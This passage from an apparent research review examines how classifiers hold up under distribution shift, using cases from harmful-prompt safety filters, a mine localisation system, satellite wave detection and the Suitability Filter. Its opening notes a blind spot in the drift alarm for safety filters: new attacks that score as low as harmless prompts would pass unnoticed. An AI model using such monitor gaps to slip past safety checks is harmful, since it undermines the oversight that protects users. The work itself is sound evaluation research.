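The alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Even a perfect filter would have set it off, because most of the new prompts were harmful and would have received high scores. A filter that gave new attacks the same low scores as harmless prompts would miss them all without setting off the alarm. Leong states this limit and describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores.

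One of the five changes was meant to test harmful passages inside long texts, but the software cut every text after 1,000 characters. As a result, the filters received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 texts. The alarm went off anyway, because long harmless texts also scored differently from the reference prompts.

### From 3,600 planned cells to 800

Before running the tests, Leong registered a plan for 3,600 cells, one for every combination of the four filters, five changes, 20 repetitions, three window sizes and three kinds of test stream. The main results cover two window sizes and one kind of stream, which leaves 800 cells. The plan also included a second alarm based on the filters' internal features, which Leong later tested only on a subset.

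The paper lists these cuts in a separate section and gives reasons for some. The largest window, 500 scores, was cut because it needed more than the 300 changed prompts available. That reason does not depend on the results, so it gives no cause to suspect that unfavourable cells were dropped. One planned filter was replaced because software was unavailable. The paper also discloses that the eight comparisons it highlights were chosen after the main results were known, which makes them weaker evidence than comparisons fixed in advance.

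The cuts are public, so readers can see which claims lost their support. The 86.8% detection rate applies to one kind of stream, with an artificial change at a known point. Leong ran 20 cells of the second kind, which used real attack prompts from public collections, and detected the change in 17. That rate, 85%, is similar, but its 95% interval runs from 64% to 95%. The third kind had only 22 example prompts, too few to estimate a detection rate.

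## Sensors in the field: new devices, later dates and fixed thresholds

People often use a sensor system for years after its makers recorded the training data. In that time they replace the devices, new people carry them, and the surroundings may change. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured the combined effect of such changes in an old silver mine in Germany.

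Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but the ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, and a smartphone can measure these differences. The classifier takes up to 14 seconds of magnetic readings from someone walking through the mine. It identifies one of 49 markers, mostly about 25 metres apart, and usually the walking direction too, giving 95 classes. The task is hard because the local distortions reach only about 1.2 microtesla, and a phone's measurement error is 0.1 to 0.45 microtesla.

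Two people collected the training data on eleven walks with three phones side by side in a bracket. Platte and colleagues then trained networks with 112 different settings under each of three splits and measured macro precision, which is the average of the precision for each class. A class's precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, or zero if the network never predicts it.

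| Test data | Median macro precision |
|---|---|
| Random pieces of the training recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone not used in training | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone not used in training | 0.532 |

Leakage inflates the top score. With the closest spacing, neighbouring pieces share 699 of their 700 readings, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. The score for a new phone may also be somewhat high, because that phone apparently recorded the same walks as the training phones.

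The random split was also a poor guide to which inputs to use. Adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by 0.167 in the random split, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 with a new person.

### A loss of 47 points

One of the two people returned 34 months later with an iPhone 16 Pro, which was not yet on sale during the first campaign. Platte and colleagues tested the old networks on the new recordings without retraining them. The networks in the breakdown below used the three field components and had no training data from this person. Their median macro precision on this person's recordings fell from 0.656 in the first campaign to 0.187 on the new walks, a loss of 47.0 points when calculated from the unrounded values.

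| How the score is calculated | Score | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| New walks, all 95 classes | 0.187 | – |
| New walks, only the 42 classes still reachable | 0.422 | 23.5 |
| New walks, also accepting an adjacent location | 0.636 | 21.4 |
| First campaign, exact location | 0.656 | 2.1 |

Half of the loss comes from the way the score is calculated. Only part of the mine was still open, so 53 of the 95 classes never occurred on the new walks. Each of these classes adds a zero to the average because it can have no correct predictions, so even a perfect classifier would have scored only 42/95, or 0.442.

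Leaving out the missing classes also hides the predictions that wrongly name them. These networks placed the walker outside the open section 18% of the time. Another set with different inputs did so 41% of the time and still had a respectable precision of 0.355 on the 42 classes. Platte and colleagues therefore report the share of such predictions next to the precision.

The 21.4-point gain from accepting adjacent locations is harder to interpret. The physical markers were removed after the first campaign, so the team reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. Some labels near the boundaries are probably wrong. Accepting a neighbour corrects for that, but it also counts some real mistakes as correct. In repeated trainings, just under 28% of the wrong predictions were in an adjacent segment. Random guessing would put 14% there, so about half of the gain is what guessing would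 produce. The median wrong prediction was four segments away, or roughly 100 metres.

The last 2.1 points therefore underestimate the real degradation. Platte and colleagues conclude that the change in the magnetic signals lowered accuracy by at most 23.4 points, the difference between 0.656 and 0.422. This is a sensible estimate but not a strict limit, because 0.656 is an average over 95 classes and the 42 reachable ones may have been easier. The archive lacks the detailed results needed to compare accuracy on the same 42. The loss also includes any effect of the new phone, so the passage of time may not account for all of it.

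### Repeated training and repeated walks

A network's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used in training, so Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 299 times. On the later walks, these networks had a median precision of 0.407 on the 42 classes, and only 5% scored below 0.392. Resampling the classes gives a much wider 95% interval, from 0.33 to 0.48. Both results come from two walks, too few to estimate how much results from a third walk would differ. More training runs would not reduce this uncertainty, as with the ten runs on the hospital slides.

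Repeated training is still useful for finding unreliable configurations. In another configuration, 34 of 77 networks collapsed during training and predicted the same place for every input. The mean precision in the first campaign was 0.325, far above the 0.011 expected from guessing, but a user who installed one of the 77 would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless network.

Platte and colleagues therefore base their decision on the 5th percentile, which must be at least five times the level of guessing, or ten times in the stricter version. The configuration with 299 runs passes both, since its 5th percentile of 0.392 is above 10/42, or 0.238. This is good evidence that the networks had learned something that lasted almost three years. But the threshold is low for a rescue service, and a network can pass it even if its accuracy has dropped.

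### Radar images of ocean waves

Internal waves travel below the sea's surface and leave bands of rougher and smoother water above them, which radar satellites can detect. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches Sentinel-1 satellite images for these bands. Experts check the scenes that the classifier flags, so every false alarm wastes their time.

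The team set aside 30,740 scenes, 5% of them with waves, and scored them once with a threshold already fixed on other data. The classifier found 1,271 of the 1,537 scenes with waves, a recall of 82.7%. It raised 100 false alarms among the 29,203 scenes without waves, a false-positive rate of 0.34%. Its precision was 1,271/1,371, or 92.7%.

As with the medical test used for screening, precision depends on how common the positive cases are. If $\pi$ is the share of scenes with waves, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate,

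$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For 10,000 scenes and the error rates above, this gives:

| Scenes with waves | Waves found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,135 | 17 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 413 | 33 | 92.7% |
| 100 | 83 | 34 | 71% |

The recall, false-positive rate and AUC are the same in every row. A balanced test can overstate a classifier's precision in operation. At a threshold of 0.5, the service's previous classifier had a precision of 79.4% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of scene, but only 19.2% on the scenes that experts had checked in operation.

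### Why the ranking barely moved

Pinelo and colleagues then tested the new classifier, with the same threshold, on 11,843 scenes that experts had judged up to about ten days after they froze their data. Both precisions below are calculated as if 5% of scenes contain waves, so a change in class frequency cannot explain the drop.

| Measure | Sealed test set | Later scenes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 |
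| False-positive rate | 0.34% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 92.7% | 81.0% |

The higher false-positive rate explains nearly all of the loss in precision, since it would lower precision to about 81% even with unchanged recall. It hardly affects the AUC, because the extra false alarms are only about 0.66% of the scenes without waves. Even if all of these scenes had gone from scoring below every scene with waves to scoring above every one, the AUC would have fallen by only 0.0066. Precision falls more because waves are rare, so among 10,000 scenes the same change adds about 62 false alarms, compared with 413 waves found.

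A higher threshold would restore the old results if every score had risen by the same amount, but if some wave-free scenes now look more like waves than before, no threshold can fully separate them from scenes with waves. The later scenes seem to have at least some of this second problem, because the average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.944 to 0.890. The ranking had become worse among the high-scoring scenes, which are the ones experts see. Pinelo and colleagues describe the classifier's discrimination as intact, which is nearly true of the AUC but not of these scenes.

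The AUC, which had been stable, also fell in live use in July and August 2026. On 41,906 scenes that experts had checked, it was 0.933, with recall of 66.9% and precision of 79.4%. Waves were present in 19% of these scenes. If they were present in 5% and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 47%. This figure is rough because experts mostly checked scenes with high scores. The way scenes reached the experts may also explain part of the fall in AUC.

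### The best threshold depends on the image

The same problem occurs in other fields. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes probes that detect when a language model is complying with a request. The probes' ranking of examples carried over well from one subject area to another, but a threshold set to give 5% false positives gave 26% to 31% in the worst cases. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (2026), which covers particle-physics classifiers, treats the threshold as part of the classifier under test, so a developer who picks a new threshold after seeing the new data is testing a different classifier.

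Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, measured how far the best threshold moves when images get worse. They used a network that draws boxes around people in photographs and gives each box a score. For each of 17 kinds of damage, they found the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

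They also trained a monitor that uses the detector's internal features for a single unlabelled image to predict precision and recall at every threshold, then picks a threshold. The fixed threshold in the table, 0.264, was chosen on clean photographs.

| Photographs | Best threshold | F1, fixed threshold | F1, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.810 | 0.806 |
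| Gaussian noise | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.484 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Pixelated | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.410 |

On badly damaged photographs, the detector gives many correct boxes low scores, so a threshold chosen on clean photographs discards people it has found. Lowering the threshold helps, but most of the loss remains. On pixelated photographs, the monitor recovers about 6 of the 51 points lost.

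The monitor raised average F1 from 0.641 to 0.660 across the clean photographs and all 17 kinds of damage. A single lower threshold of 0.175 for every image reached 0.654, about two thirds of the gain, without any monitor. Lower thresholds also more than doubled false alarms, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image, which would be a poor trade-off for the wave service.

The monitor can help less under conditions missing from its training. When Becker and colleagues left frosted-glass blur out of its training, its gain on that blur fell from 0.066 to 0.032, which was slightly less than the gain from using one lower threshold for all images. When they left out Gaussian noise, the monitor kept almost all of its gain, probably because three similar kinds of noise were still in training. On real driving photographs, a separate threshold for each kind of weather raised F1 for vehicles by at most 0.014, so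 the large shifts under artificial damage may be a poor guide to ordinary roads.

A few labels from the new setting can be enough to correct a threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports tests of a detector for misbehaviour in AI systems. Choosing the threshold on ten random labelled examples per benchmark raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, three quarters of the gain from using many more labels. The benefit varied and was almost zero on the benchmarks with validated labels. An automatic correction for class frequency, which needs no labels, made the results worse.

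Thresholds can also distort comparisons between classifiers. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method for predicting diabetes seemed to raise F1 by 0.089 in a population where the disease was more common. The advantage disappeared when the older method's threshold was also chosen using the original data.

### The Suitability Filter

Yu and colleagues compared ways to estimate accuracy without labels from the new setting, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) sets out the same problem for radar. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use a five-step method to address the narrower question of whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin $m$ that the user fixed in advance.

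1. The developer keeps two labelled sets from the original setting out of training. The user supplies unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
2. For every input, the software computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the two highest scores.
3. On one labelled set, it fits a logistic regression that uses the signals to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct.
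4. It applies this regression to the other labelled set (the test set) and to the user's inputs. The average predicted probability of a correct answer is the estimated accuracy on each.
5. It runs a non-inferiority test on the two averages.

The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar p_{\text{user}} + m - \bar p_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{user}}^2/n_{\text{user}} + s_{\text{test}}^2/n_{\text{test}}}},$$

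where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability, $s$ its standard deviation across inputs and $n$ the number of inputs. With large samples and a 5% significance level, the filter answers "suitable" if $t$ is above about 1.64. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive", which can mean that accuracy has fallen too far or that the sample is too small.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the test set and 88% on the user's data. Each set has 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the margin is 5 points. Then $t = 0.03/0.0089 \approx 3.4$, and the classifier passes. If the estimate on the user's data were 86%, $t$ would be about 1.1 and the result would be "inconclusive", even though the estimated loss of 4 points is within the margin.

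Pouget and colleagues tested the filter with a margin of zero on three datasets from WILDS. It was right in 91.9% of tests on satellite photographs from later years, 97.5% on microscope images from new batches of experiments, and 93.3% on online comments grouped by the people they mention. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 satellite tests where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Its mistakes were mostly near the margin, where it returned "suitable" for some classifiers that had become slightly worse and often returned "inconclusive" for ones that had become up to 3 points better.

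The perfect record on larger drops is weaker evidence than 8,400 independent tests would be. The nearly 29,000 satellite tests reuse 46 groups of photographs and three trained networks, with 210 choices of reference data for each pairing of group and network. Some groups also overlap. For example, the group of all photographs from 2016 includes the European ones from that year.

### Where the filter errs

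The regression learns from the original setting when to trust the classifier, and what it learns may not hold elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that confidence estimates that are accurate on the training distribution may collapse under shift. On later satellite photographs, the filter often overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true loss was larger. It still detected large losses because its estimates also fell, though by less than the true accuracy did.

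Overestimating accuracy matters more when the margin is above zero. In the example, if the filter's estimated accuracy of 88% is 4 points too high, its true accuracy is 84%. That is a loss of 6 points, yet the classifier passes with a margin of 5. In a trial with this margin, Pouget and colleagues found that such errors led to more wrong approvals. The results with a margin of zero are therefore a poor guide for a user who can tolerate some loss.

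They propose correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the new setting:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{user}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. If the estimate on the test set is exact, the corrected margin in the example is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 point, and the classifier no longer passes. But a user with labels can also measure the accuracy directly. The correction is mainly useful for later batches without labels, as long as the filter's error stays about the same.

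The filter's performance also depends on which signals it uses. When Pouget and colleagues used only the spread of the classifier's raw scores, the filter approved 81% of the cases in which accuracy on later satellite photographs had fallen. Using only the highest raw score worked about as well as using all 12 signals.

The method also assumes that the user's sample is representative, that nobody manipulates it, and that only the inputs have changed. Pouget and colleagues state that the method does not cover changes in class frequency. It cannot detect a change that affects only the correct labels, because its signals all depend only on the input and the classifier. If fraudsters start sending exactly the parcel messages that couriers used to send, a message filter's confidence scores will stay the same, and the Suitability Filter will approve the message filter.

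The Suitability Filter tests accuracy, which may not be the measure that matters to the user. On the later wave scenes, the wave classifier's precision fell by almost 12 points, but its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to about 98.1%. With a margin of 1 point, the filter could correctly approve the classifier.
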